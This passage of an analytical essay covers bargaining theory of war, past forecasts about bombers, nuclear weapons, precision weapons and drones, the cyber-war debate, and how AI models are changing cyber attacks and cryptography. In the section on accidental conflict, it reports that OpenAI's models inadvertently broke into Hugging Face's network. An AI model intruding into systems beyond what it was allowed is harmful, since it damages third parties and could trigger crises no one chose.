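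Speed matters more in another realist tradition, which treats war as a failure of bargaining. James Fearon and Robert Powell argued that a declining state may fight because its rising rival can't credibly promise to be generous later. A fast shift makes this more likely. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points. The leader has a 70% chance of winning a war today and a 50% chance after the transition, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. Fighting now is worth 70 − 10 = 60 points to the leader. After the transition, the rival can push it down to 50 − 10 = 40. The most the rival can offer for peace is to let the leader have everything until the transition is over. If the leader values each year's benefits 5% less than the previous year's, that offer is worth 87 points in a 30-year transition, compared with 60 for war. In a three-year transition it is worth only 49, so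 the leader does better by attacking. The same is true of any transition shorter than about eight years.

With nuclear weapons, attacking is no longer the better choice. If each side would lose 60 points in a war, attacking now is worth only 10 points, while three years of having everything are worth 14, even if the leader gets nothing afterwards. This holds only if the leader's deterrent survives the transition, and a leader might think it wouldn't if it feared that AI would soon let a rival destroy the leader's missiles.

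People do seem to reason partly in this way. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley gave Americans descriptions of a dispute in which the United States was losing power to a rival. The larger the shift, the more they supported using force. When the United States was gaining power instead, most did not want to exploit its new strength. Earlier public promises to respect the existing division of territory weakened the effect of a large shift, although bargaining theorists usually dismiss such promises as empty. Tingley varied the size of the shift but not its speed, and members of the public may not choose as presidents do. Still, the result gives governments a reason to make such promises before a transition starts, because a three-year transition would leave little time to negotiate them.

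The United States leads in AI, so it may well be the first country to grow at 30% a year. If it did so for three years while China grew at 5%, China's economy would fall from 64% to 34% of the size of America's. Power transition theory implies that the danger of war should then fall, because China would be further from parity, whereas bargaining theory implies that it should rise, because China would have a reason to act before its position got worse. The two theories therefore have opposite implications for whether a larger American lead in AI would make war less likely, even though both belong to the realist tradition or lie close to it.

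## Earlier predictions about revolutionary weapons

Both theories assume that a lead in AI would give a state military power it could use. People made similar claims about bombers, nuclear weapons, precision weapons and drones, and those claims can now be compared with events.

### Bombers

The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that aircraft would make armies and navies secondary. He predicted that bombers would fly over the front line and attack cities with explosives, fire and poison gas, and that terrified civilians would soon force their governments to make peace. Douhet thought defence was nearly hopeless, because the defender could not guard every target an attacker might choose.

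Stanley Baldwin, a senior member of the British cabinet, took a similar view in *A Fear for the Future* (Baldwin, 1932), a speech to Parliament on 10 November 1932. He said that "the bomber will always get through", because bombers were fast and the sky around a large town was too big to patrol. He thought bombers could hit any town within range in the first five minutes of a war, and asked whose morale would break first.

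In 1937, British planners estimated the casualties from a German bombing campaign. They assumed that Germany would drop 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days and that each ton would kill or injure 50 people, a ratio they took from a few raids in the First World War. They therefore expected 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 deaths. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. The ratio was far too high, and the expected mass panic did not occur.

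Baldwin's sentence was nearly true, however. British bombers flew about 364,000 missions during the war and lost about 8,300 aircraft, so about 98% of flights returned. But at a loss rate of 2.3% per mission, a crew had only a 50% chance of surviving a standard tour of 30 missions. At 5%, the chance would have been 21%. Defenders could therefore succeed without stopping every raid, as long as they inflicted losses that the attacker couldn't sustain over a long campaign.

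Radar, which British scientists first demonstrated in 1935, made this much easier. In March 1936 a member of Parliament asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, whether better defences had proved him wrong. He said only that there had been "valuable progress", according to UK Parliament's *Air defence*. Airminded, a history blog, describes another debate in which he said that a strong air force could make an attacker wonder whether the attack was worth it.

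Bombers that got through often missed. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Allied bombing killed at least 300,000 German civilians, yet German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944. Bombing did much more damage after that, as attacks on fuel plants cut Germany's output of aviation fuel by more than 90% between April and September 1944. But achieving this took years and thousands of heavy bombers, and armies still had to conquer Germany. Japan fits Douhet's theory better, since it surrendered before anyone invaded its main islands. But by then it had also lost most of its navy, atomic bombs had destroyed two of its cities, and the Soviet Union had joined the war against it.

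### Nuclear weapons and their spread

Bernard Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima, and within days he had switched from writing about sea power to writing about the atomic bomb. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) accepted that fighters and anti-aircraft guns had worked well against ordinary bombers, but thought they could not work well enough against bombers carrying atomic weapons. His example was 28 August 1944, when British defences shot down 97 of 101 German flying bombs. He wrote that if the other four had been atomic bombs, the survivors in London would not have thought it a good record.

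If defence could not protect cities, safety would depend on the ability to retaliate in kind, because an attacker that expected to lose its own cities would have little to gain. Brodie concluded that the main purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, would now be to prevent them. His forecast was conditional, and in passages that Arms Control Wonk (2012) reprints, he warned that the bomb would encourage aggression if a state could use it without fear of retaliation. He also thought the bomb might deter attacks on great powers without preventing the crises that lead to war.

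This has largely held. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war. They have fought on a smaller scale, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025. In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's director said the 2025 conflict challenged the logic of deterrence. But the fighting stopped after four days, and Brodie had not claimed that nuclear states would never clash.

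Luck may explain part of this peace, as it may explain part of the wider peace between great powers. An essay from the Hoover Institution also criticises Brodie's book for drawing permanent rules from two bombed cities, when a bomb of that size might do little damage to a hardened target. That objection was fair in 1946 but became much weaker in the 1950s, when both superpowers built hydrogen bombs hundreds of times more powerful. Brodie's forecast probably did better than Douhet's because it depended only on a few leaders seeing that they would lose their cities, rather than on how millions of civilians would behave under attack.

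Early fears about how many states would get the bomb were much less accurate. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face 25. He reasoned that a country needed only 10 or 15 tests to develop a weapon two or three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

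There were six nuclear powers in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, counting India, which had tested a device the year before. Today there are nine, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs and later dismantled them. According to SIPRI, the nine had about 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026. The number of nuclear powers has grown by five since 1963, whereas Kennedy feared it would grow by 11 to 16 by 1975.

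Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he said all this might happen "unless we are successful". Five months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests everywhere except underground. This only partly met his condition, so his forecast is hard to score. The partial ban can't explain most of the gap between the forecast and what happened, because India tested underground and Israel built its weapons without a confirmed test. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, American promises to defend allies, and American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan probably mattered more. Fear of the future Kennedy described was one reason for these policies, so his warning may have helped to prevent it. The nuclear specialists whom Tetlock scored decades later judged one country at a time and did much better.

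### Precision weapons

In 1991, an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks. Many analysts saw this as the start of a "revolution in military affairs", in which sensors, computers and guided bombs would let an army destroy its enemy from a distance. According to a 1995 study for the US Army by Kievit and Metz, some expected a small but very advanced American force to protect the country's interests with unprecedented efficiency.

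The American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich made a more careful case in *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), which defined a military revolution as a change in which armies combine new technology with new ways of fighting and organising, often becoming at least ten times as effective. He thought the next one might take ten or fifteen years, or several decades. He didn't think it had already happened in the Gulf War, when American forces used about 9,000 laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as they had dropped on South-East Asia in 1972. He compared the war to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where British tanks and aircraft together broke the German line before anyone knew how to exploit the gap. He also warned that America's lead might not last.

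The coalition lost far fewer troops in the 1991 Gulf War than almost anyone expected. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, reports that Iraq killed only 240 of 795,000 coalition troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Analysts had tried hard to predict casualties before the war, but the best published forecast was about three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly over 200 times too high.

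Biddle attributed this to the combination of advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes, which the weapons made far more damaging. The Iraqi Republican Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in, which marked their positions without stopping a shell. Its forward posts also failed to warn the main force that American troops were coming. Biddle did not think technology alone could explain the outcome, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and many of their crews fought back. US Marines in 1960s tanks, without the army's heat-sensing sights, also lost fewer tanks than the army did.

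To test this, he used computer simulations of one battle, known as 73 Easting, in which an American regiment attacked with 68 armoured vehicles.

| Simulated conditions | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but don't dig in properly | About 2 |
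| Americans have no heat-sensing sights | 16 |
| Americans have neither those sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| American formation is strung out | More than 25 |

Either Iraqi mistake alone was enough for an easy American victory, but if the Iraqis had made neither, American forces with the same technology would have suffered terrible losses. These are simulations of a single battle in open desert, so the exact numbers matter less than the large differences between them. Biddle concluded that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, and that the results of wars would vary more, without a general shift to quick victories.

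The later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq partly support him. The Taliban lost power in 2001 after about two months of American bombing, which local fighters and a few hundred Americans on the ground helped direct. In 2003, American troops reached Baghdad in three weeks. About two-thirds of the bombs and missiles used against Iraq that year were guided, compared with less than a tenth in 1991. But most of the roughly 7,000 American troops who died in the two wars died in the fighting that followed, along with far more Iraqis and Afghans, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Precision weapons are of limited use against an enemy who hides among civilians, or in building a government.

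How accurate Krepinevich's forecast seems depends on when one judges it. A 2002 foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 1992), the Pentagon assessment behind his article, says that it had held up well. The foreword came from the office that had commissioned the assessment, at a time when the Taliban appeared beaten. A few years later, with American troops stuck in two insurgencies, fewer people would have agreed. Three decades after he wrote it, his description of armies that find and hit far more targets, over a far larger area and in far less time, fits the war in Ukraine quite well.

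### Drones

By 2021, many commentators were calling drones revolutionary, especially after Azerbaijan used them to defeat Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) disputed this. It tested the claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak states match strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. It argued that air forces and air defences compete to find each other while staying hidden, and that drones are slow, and are easy to shoot down or jam unless a skilled force supports them. It found that the results of the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh depended on air defence, electronic warfare and training, and it advised governments to be cautious about redesigning their armed forces around drones.

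They meant large drones, which weigh more than 600 kg and fly at medium altitude for many hours. They were mostly right about these. Ukraine's Turkish-made drones destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, then did much less once Russia had organised its air defences. Later that year, another of their articles, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, again argued that people were exaggerating the attacker's advantage.

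Small drones changed the war instead. Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). In September they caused 32,739 of Russia's 46,230 losses, about 70%. The area in which drones can hit almost anything that moves reaches 20 km, and tanks have become rare near the front. Ukraine checks video of each hit, but its units earn points towards new equipment for every one, so they have a reason to overstate the count. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) gives a share higher than 70%, from a former defence minister, but it is a share of strikes, many of which cause no casualties.

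The sceptics' reasoning failed for cheap drones. A large military drone costs millions of dollars, so its owner can't afford to lose many. Small drones that pilots steer through a video headset cost about $500 each. If nine out of ten miss or lose their signal, each hit still costs only $5,000, while a tank costs millions. An air defence that stops 90% of attacks would have destroyed a bomber force in the Second World War, but it isn't enough against drones this cheap.

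Their idea of a contest between hiding and finding is still useful. When Russian troops attacked under fog on 13 November 2026, Ukraine's drone forces hit 437 soldiers, down from 688 the day before, according to *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026). Both armies jam radio signals and have responded to jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable.

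They were also right that drones would not favour the attacker. In Ukraine, drones inflict very heavy losses on attacking forces, and the front moves slowly. Close combat continues because soldiers still have to take and hold ground. The claim that drones help weaker states looks more plausible than it did in 2022, because Ukraine has used them to make up for a shortage of soldiers and shells. However, Russia has copied most of Ukraine's methods.

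Whether this is a revolution depends on the definition. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, argued that drones had not fundamentally changed war and would not decide the war in Ukraine. By late 2026 the first claim is hard to defend, but the second may still be right. Weapons can change how a war is fought without deciding it quickly. Artillery, for example, caused most of the casualties in the First World War but did not give either side a quick victory.

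### Comparing the forecasts

| Forecast | Expected mechanism | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers will win wars quickly (Douhet, 1921; Baldwin shared the fear, 1932) | No defence is possible, so civilians panic | About 60,000 British civilians killed, against a forecast of 600,000; war lasted six years | Right that most bombers get through, wrong about panic and speed |
| Nuclear weapons will deter attacks on great powers (Brodie, 1946) | Fear of retaliation | No nuclear use in war since 1945; limited clashes | Largely held |
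| 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s (Kennedy, 1963) | Cheap testing, unless banned | Seven in 1975, nine today | Far too high, though the condition was partly met |
| Precision weapons will transform war, perhaps over decades (Krepinevich, 1994) | Technology combined with new organisations | Easy victories over armies, then about 7,000 American deaths in two long wars | Held in part, more slowly than enthusiasts expected |
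| Drones have not revolutionised war (Calcara and colleagues, 2022) | Air defence and jamming defeat them | About 70% of Russian losses in September 2026 | Right about large drones, overtaken by small ones |

The enthusiasts tended to exaggerate how quickly a weapon would win wars. They were better at predicting what it could physically do than how people would respond to it. Bombers reached cities and guided bombs hit their targets, but civilians endured the bombing and insurgents hid. Kennedy, too, underestimated how governments would respond to the danger. This is a reason to trust forecasts of what an AI system will be able to do more than forecasts that a rival will give in to whoever owns the system.

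Sceptics of revolutionary weapons can be right in most years and still miss the change that matters, just like a conflict forecaster who always predicts no change. A general who accepted the case against drones in 2022 and bought none would have been in serious trouble by 2024.

Five well-known forecasts also can't show how often such forecasts come true, because people tend to remember the weapons they argued about. They have mostly forgotten the compressed-air guns that fired dynamite from an American warship in 1898, and the nuclear-powered bomber on which the United States spent about $1 billion before cancelling it in 1961. They also rarely discuss undisputed successes, such as radio and satellite navigation. Krepinevich's list of up to ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century similarly leaves out every promising weapon that failed.

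Suppose people had predicted great things of 100 new weapons, 20 of which caused lasting arguments, and half of those 20 succeeded. Someone who counted only these famous cases would estimate a success rate of 50%. The true rate would be 30% if 20 of the other 80 succeeded without dispute and the rest failed quietly, or 70% if 60 of them succeeded. The famous cases would be the same either way, so they are more useful for learning how forecasts go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

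### Who can use a new weapon

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that we can predict who will benefit from a military innovation by looking at how much each unit costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Innovations that are expensive and require a lot of change, such as aircraft carriers, spread slowly and give their first users a long advantage. Expensive ones that fit existing organisations favour rich states. Cheap ones that require a lot of change favour young or flexible groups. Horowitz's example was suicide bombing, which newer militant groups took up more readily than older ones with settled methods.

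Aircraft carriers show why money isn't enough to lead in a new kind of weapon. Britain led in naval aviation after the First World War but soon lost its lead to the United States and Japan. Krepinevich points out that Japan did so with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's, though it could not keep up as the Second World War went on for years. Ukraine also changed its military to make use of its cheap drones. It created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and it lets units exchange their points for drones and jamming equipment in an internal marketplace.

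Horowitz's approach works best once the cost of a weapon is clear. In 2020, an analyst thinking of the American Reaper, at about $30 million each, would have classed drones as expensive and expected rich states to gain most. AI is similarly hard to classify. Training the most advanced models costs billions of dollars, which only a few companies and states can afford, but running a copy is cheap by comparison, and open models a few months behind the best are free to download. If that continues, the army that gains most from AI may be the one most willing to reorganise around it, even if another country builds the better model.

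## The dispute over whether cyber weapons would transform war

Scholars had a similar dispute about cyber weapons, which are computer code used to disrupt or damage an opponent's systems. Some argued that existing theory could not make sense of the new weapon, a stronger claim than enthusiasts had made about bombers or drones. People often say the same about AI, and the claim about cyber weapons is now old enough to check against the record of cyber attacks.

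### From cyberwar to a cyber Pearl Harbor

In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993) predicted that the advantage in future wars would go to the side that knew more about its enemy and hid more about itself, rather than to the side with the larger or more mobile army. By cyberwar they meant disrupting or destroying an enemy's military information and communication systems. Hacking was only one way to do this, and they compared cyberwar to Mongol warfare and Germany's blitzkrieg. The war in Ukraine partly supports their prediction, since each side tries to find the other's forces and hide its own, but mass still matters there because both sides use drones and shells by the million.

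Later warnings described attacks on whole countries. In *Cyber War* (2010), Robert Knake and the former White House adviser Richard Clarke imagined an attack that took 15 minutes to black out American cities, set refineries on fire and derail trains, killing thousands. Leon Panetta, then head of the CIA, told the Senate in 2011 that the next Pearl Harbor could well be a cyber attack. By 2016, 73% of Americans thought cyberterrorism was a critical threat, according to E-International Relations.

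### Kello's case for new theory

Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations, argued in a 2013 article that his field had neglected cyber weapons and needed new concepts for them. Goldsmith (2013), in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, quotes the article's introduction and calls the article a rare effort to work out how international relations theory should apply to cyber war. Kello accepted that cyber weapons had not fundamentally changed the nature of war. But he argued that they let attackers do serious harm without starting a war, and that scholars who think only in terms of war and peace will miss this.

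Kello also feared that civilian hackers could push two governments into a crisis that neither wanted. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, hackers, many of them probably private citizens, flooded the websites of its banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a published exchange of letters with Lindsay, Kello points out that Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause.

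This is a problem for Waltz's version of realism, which treats states as the actors that matter. But other scholars had been studying companies, terrorist groups and activists since at least the 1970s, so a theorist could account for the Estonian case by choosing a different theory instead of building a new one. Kello later did something close to this in *The Virtual Weapon and International Order*, which adapts existing theory to cyber conflict.

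### Why the sceptics expected little

Rid (2012), in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, argued that cyber war had never happened and probably never would. He defined an act of war as potentially lethal, political, and a means of forcing an opponent to do something. He said no cyber attack had yet met all three conditions, and classed the known ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place*, replied that Rid had not thought carefully enough about how force, violence and lethality are related. That seems right, because most people would call bombing an empty radar station an act of war, even if nobody could have died.

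In any case, governments can't work out what they should fear from a definition. Rid makes a more useful point in his reply, *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013), where he argues that code cannot hurt people directly. An attacker who wants to kill people has to find a machine that could kill them and take control of it, which is much harder than crashing a website.

In "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013), Gartzke set aside the question of definitions and asked what an attacker would gain. States use force either to take something or to frighten an opponent into giving it up. Hackers can't occupy territory, and engineers can usually repair the damage from a cyberattack within days. Gartzke imagined that the bombs Japan dropped on Pearl Harbor had disabled ships for only a few days or weeks. The attack would have brought the United States into the war without weakening it for long, so it would have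 made sense only if an invasion fleet was close behind.

Threats have a different weakness. The attacker can't prove that a threat is real without making the attack less effective. Suppose a country would lose 100 points from an attack on its power grid and 20 from giving in to the attacker's demand. If its leaders think there is a 10% chance that the threat is real, they expect to lose 10 points on average by refusing, so they refuse. If the attacker proves the threat by revealing the flaw it would use, engineers repair the flaw, the possible loss falls to perhaps 5 points, and the leaders still refuse. Gartzke contrasted this with stealth aircraft. Other countries have known about these aircraft for decades but have been slow to find a defence, so a country that has them can threaten to use them without making them less effective.

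Criminals do coerce people through computers. Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and then sell it the key. In 2021 the owner of the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, paid one such gang about $4.4 million. This method gets around Gartzke's problem because the damage lasts until the victim pays. It has worked for sums that a company can afford, but no government is known to have given up territory this way.

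The political scientist Jon Lindsay examined Stuxnet, the code that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Many people saw it as proof that cheap code could now replace bombs. Lindsay notes in the exchange with Kello that the Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but it excluded the staff, expertise and equipment that American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had. The attackers needed years of planning even though the plant used default passwords and had not repaired publicly known flaws. They also reduced the plant's efficiency instead of wrecking it, apparently because they feared discovery.

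In "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare" (2013), Lindsay concluded that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and that attack is harder and defence easier than people assume. Stuxnet was a single operation, so it is weak evidence for such general claims. But it was the best example for people who expected cyber weapons to transform war, and it shows that physical sabotage of this kind was beyond most hackers.

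Lennart Maschmeyer offered a more general explanation in "The Subversive Trilemma" (2021). He argued that attackers want speed, intensity and control, but that gaining more of one usually means losing some of the others. They work inside a system that someone else designed and could lock them out of. If they hurry, they understand the system less well, so they achieve less or make mistakes. If they aim for a large effect, they are more likely to be noticed or to cause damage they didn't intend.

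Russian attacks on Ukraine illustrate this. In December 2015, after many months of preparation, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. In 2017 they released NotPetya, code that spread by itself and wiped computers across Ukraine. It also reached companies around the world, including Russian ones, and did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate. NotPetya was far more destructive than the grid attack, but its makers had lost control of it.

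### What the data show

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals had any, and those 20 averaged one incident every two years. None of the incidents killed anyone, and Stuxnet was among the most severe. Lindsay summarized the activity as regional and restrained rather than global and disruptive.

Their count leaves out incidents that went unnoticed or were kept secret. If there were nine hidden incidents for every known one, the 20 pairs would have averaged five a year each, which would no longer look like restraint. Most of the hidden incidents would probably be espionage, though, because a blackout or a burning refinery is hard to conceal. The figures are therefore better evidence that severe attacks were rare than that all attacks were rare.

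When asked where all the severe cyber attacks were, Kello replied by asking where all the nuclear attacks were. States may hold back from severe cyber attacks because they fear retaliation, as they do with nuclear weapons. But the United States showed what nuclear weapons can do when it used two of them on cities, and nothing similar has shown that a cyber attack could cripple a country. Kello's reply also makes his view hard to test, since both a catastrophe and the absence of one would fit it.

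An ongoing war is a better test, because the two sides have much less reason to hold back. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared 1,841 cyber attacks with 26,289 military operations in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. If hacking had helped on the battlefield, the fighting should have changed after cyber attacks. They found no such pattern, although each side did respond to the other's physical attacks. Hackers also had trouble keeping up with events at the front. However, most of the cyber attacks were fairly simple, so the result is weak evidence about what a first-rate operation could do.

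Russia carried out a skilled cyber operation on 24 February 2022, about an hour before its troops crossed the border into Ukraine. Hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that belonged to the American company Viasat and was used by Ukraine's army. The attack also cut off remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Ukraine still held Kyiv. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian official, first called the attack a huge loss of communications, but later said that the army had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite link as a backup.

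This attack fits Gartzke's theory well. A strong state used it alongside an invasion of a weaker neighbour to gain a temporary advantage. Russia then launched dozens of attacks that wiped computers in ministries and companies, without any clear effect on the front. In December 2023, hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside Kyivstar's network since at least May. Most services were back within days.

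Missiles did much more harm to the power supply. In November 2022, after several weeks of missile and drone strikes on the grid, Ukraine's president said more than 10 million people had no electricity. A government already at war has little reason to spend months breaking into a power station's computers when it can hit the transformers. Ukraine also had eight years of practice at defending its networks and help from American technology companies, so a less prepared country might have done worse.

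### Constant competition and espionage

The sceptics were mostly right about war, but they paid less attention to what states could gain without going to war. In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Harknett and Smeets (2020) argued that scholars should study long campaigns of linked operations, because many small thefts and intrusions can improve a state's position even if none of them would justify a military response.

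There are plenty of examples of hacking for espionage and theft. In 2015, the American government admitted that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2020, it discovered that Russian spies had hidden code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, which about 18,000 customers had installed. According to the FBI, North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The Bybit theft counts against the claim that cyber weapons mainly help strong states.

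Lindsay wrote in 2014 that cyber operations were more useful for espionage, piracy and protest than for war, but he described espionage as only one of many inputs into a decision or an industry. Espionage may matter more for AI, because a spy who copies a leading model's weights obtains something that cost its owner billions of dollars to produce.

*Is Cyber Revolutionary or Barely Relevant in Modern Warfare?* (Healey 2025) gives another reason not to treat the sceptics' verdict as final. Most cyber conflicts have taken place in the fairly peaceful decades after the Cold War, and Healey expects more crises between high-tech powers. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure in the United States for at least five years, apparently to disrupt it in a future conflict. This is compatible with Gartzke's theory, since China could combine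 such an attack with an invasion of Taiwan, but nobody has seen how much damage the attack would do.

### How AI has changed cyber attacks

AI should weaken some of these obstacles more than others. Lindsay and Maschmeyer emphasised the skill, money and time that cyber operations require, and AI could reduce all three. It does much less to change the fact that hackers can't hold territory.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), which would have reached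 the same level around November.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the rise may have come from people searching harder. The maintainers of curl, a very heavily checked program, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in the model's results. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the new one was better at judging which were real and serious.

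*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. As Quinn reported, the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Maschmeyer's trade-off matters most against real targets, which have staff who watch for intruders and respond to them.

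Faster attacks are especially dangerous for organisations that are slow to fix flaws. Suppose organisations fix a newly published flaw at a steady rate, with the last finishing after 60 days. If attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, half of the organisations are still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts that to two days, 97% are. In August, more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter's prediction of more attacks on hospitals and water plants may well prove correct without any government gaining power over another.

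### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

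The joint statement followed a confusing week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack on newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. The National Security Agency then urged a faster move to those standards, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The weaknesses described in the joint statement affect older methods, not the new standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes American agencies as saying that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

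These findings matter for Gartzke's argument because he assumed that defenders could quickly repair a flaw once they knew of it, whereas replacing cryptography takes years. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI hope to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A state that could break widely used cryptography could therefore reveal the ability and still keep much of its advantage, as with stealth aircraft. It would more likely keep the ability secret and read other countries' messages, including any it had recorded years before. That would be a large gain in espionage, which the sceptics had underrated, but the gain would end as other countries changed their systems.

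AI could also make ordinary threats more believable. In the power grid example, the attacker knew of only one flaw and could no longer use it after revealing it. An attacker who knew of a hundred could reveal one as proof and keep the rest. If the target's leaders then thought there was a 50% chance that the main threat was real, they would lose 50 points on average by refusing and 20 by giving in. But defenders can also use AI to search their own systems, including code that outsiders never see. Whether such threats work will depend on whether attackers find flaws faster than defenders find and fix them, and the public evidence doesn't yet show which side will be faster.

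Kello's worry about accidental conflict looks stronger than it did in 2014. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently broke into Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Both companies are American, so no government had to decide whether it was under attack. If the victim had been a Chinese state company during a crisis over Taiwan, officials in Beijing might have had only hours to judge whether Washington was responsible. Gartzke was calm mainly because people rarely attack unless they expect to gain something, but that is less reassuring when an AI system can break into a network without anyone having decided to attack it.

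## Historical analogies in foreign policy and in arguments about AI

Officials who had only hours to interpret such a break-in would probably compare it with a crisis they already knew. A historical analogy is an inference that a present case will turn out as a past one did because the two are alike in some respects. It is a forecast from a very small sample, often a single case. Leaders have relied on such forecasts in decisions about war, and many proposals for governing AI rest on a comparison with nuclear weapons.

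### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argued that leaders use analogies to decide what to do, and not only to defend decisions they have already made. He listed six tasks that an analogy helps a leader perform: define the situation, judge the stakes, find a policy, predict whether that policy will succeed, judge whether it is morally right, and recognize its dangers.

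Khong tested this on the American decisions to fight in Vietnam. By early 1965 South Vietnam's government was losing to communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of the North in March, and in July decided to raise the number of American troops from 75,000 to 125,000, with more to follow. His advisers drew on three earlier events. In Korea, American troops had saved the South after a Northern invasion in 1950. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Adolf Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, hoping to avoid war. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communist forces had captured a French garrison, and France soon gave up its rule in Indochina.

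| Task | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A communist North is attacking the South | An aggressor is testing the democracies | Nationalists are fighting a foreign army |
| Judge the stakes | High, since other allies are watching | A world war | Much lower than Washington thinks |
| Find a policy | Send troops | Stand firm | Cut losses |
| Predict success | Likely | Likely, if the response comes early | Unlikely |
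| Judge morality | Right to defend a victim | Wrong to abandon a small country | Doubtful |
| Warn of dangers | China may join the war | Concessions lead to a bigger war | A long war that ends in defeat |

The comparison with Korea fits Johnson's choice best. Munich gave him a reason to fight but no guidance on how much force to use. China had entered the Korean War after American troops advanced towards its border, so anyone comparing Vietnam to Korea had reason both to fight and to hold back. On 27 July, Johnson described five options to his National Security Council, from an all-out bombing campaign to withdrawal. He chose to send the troops his commanders said they needed without calling up the reserves. Khong argues that a general wish to contain communism would explain why Johnson fought, but not why he rejected the more forceful options.

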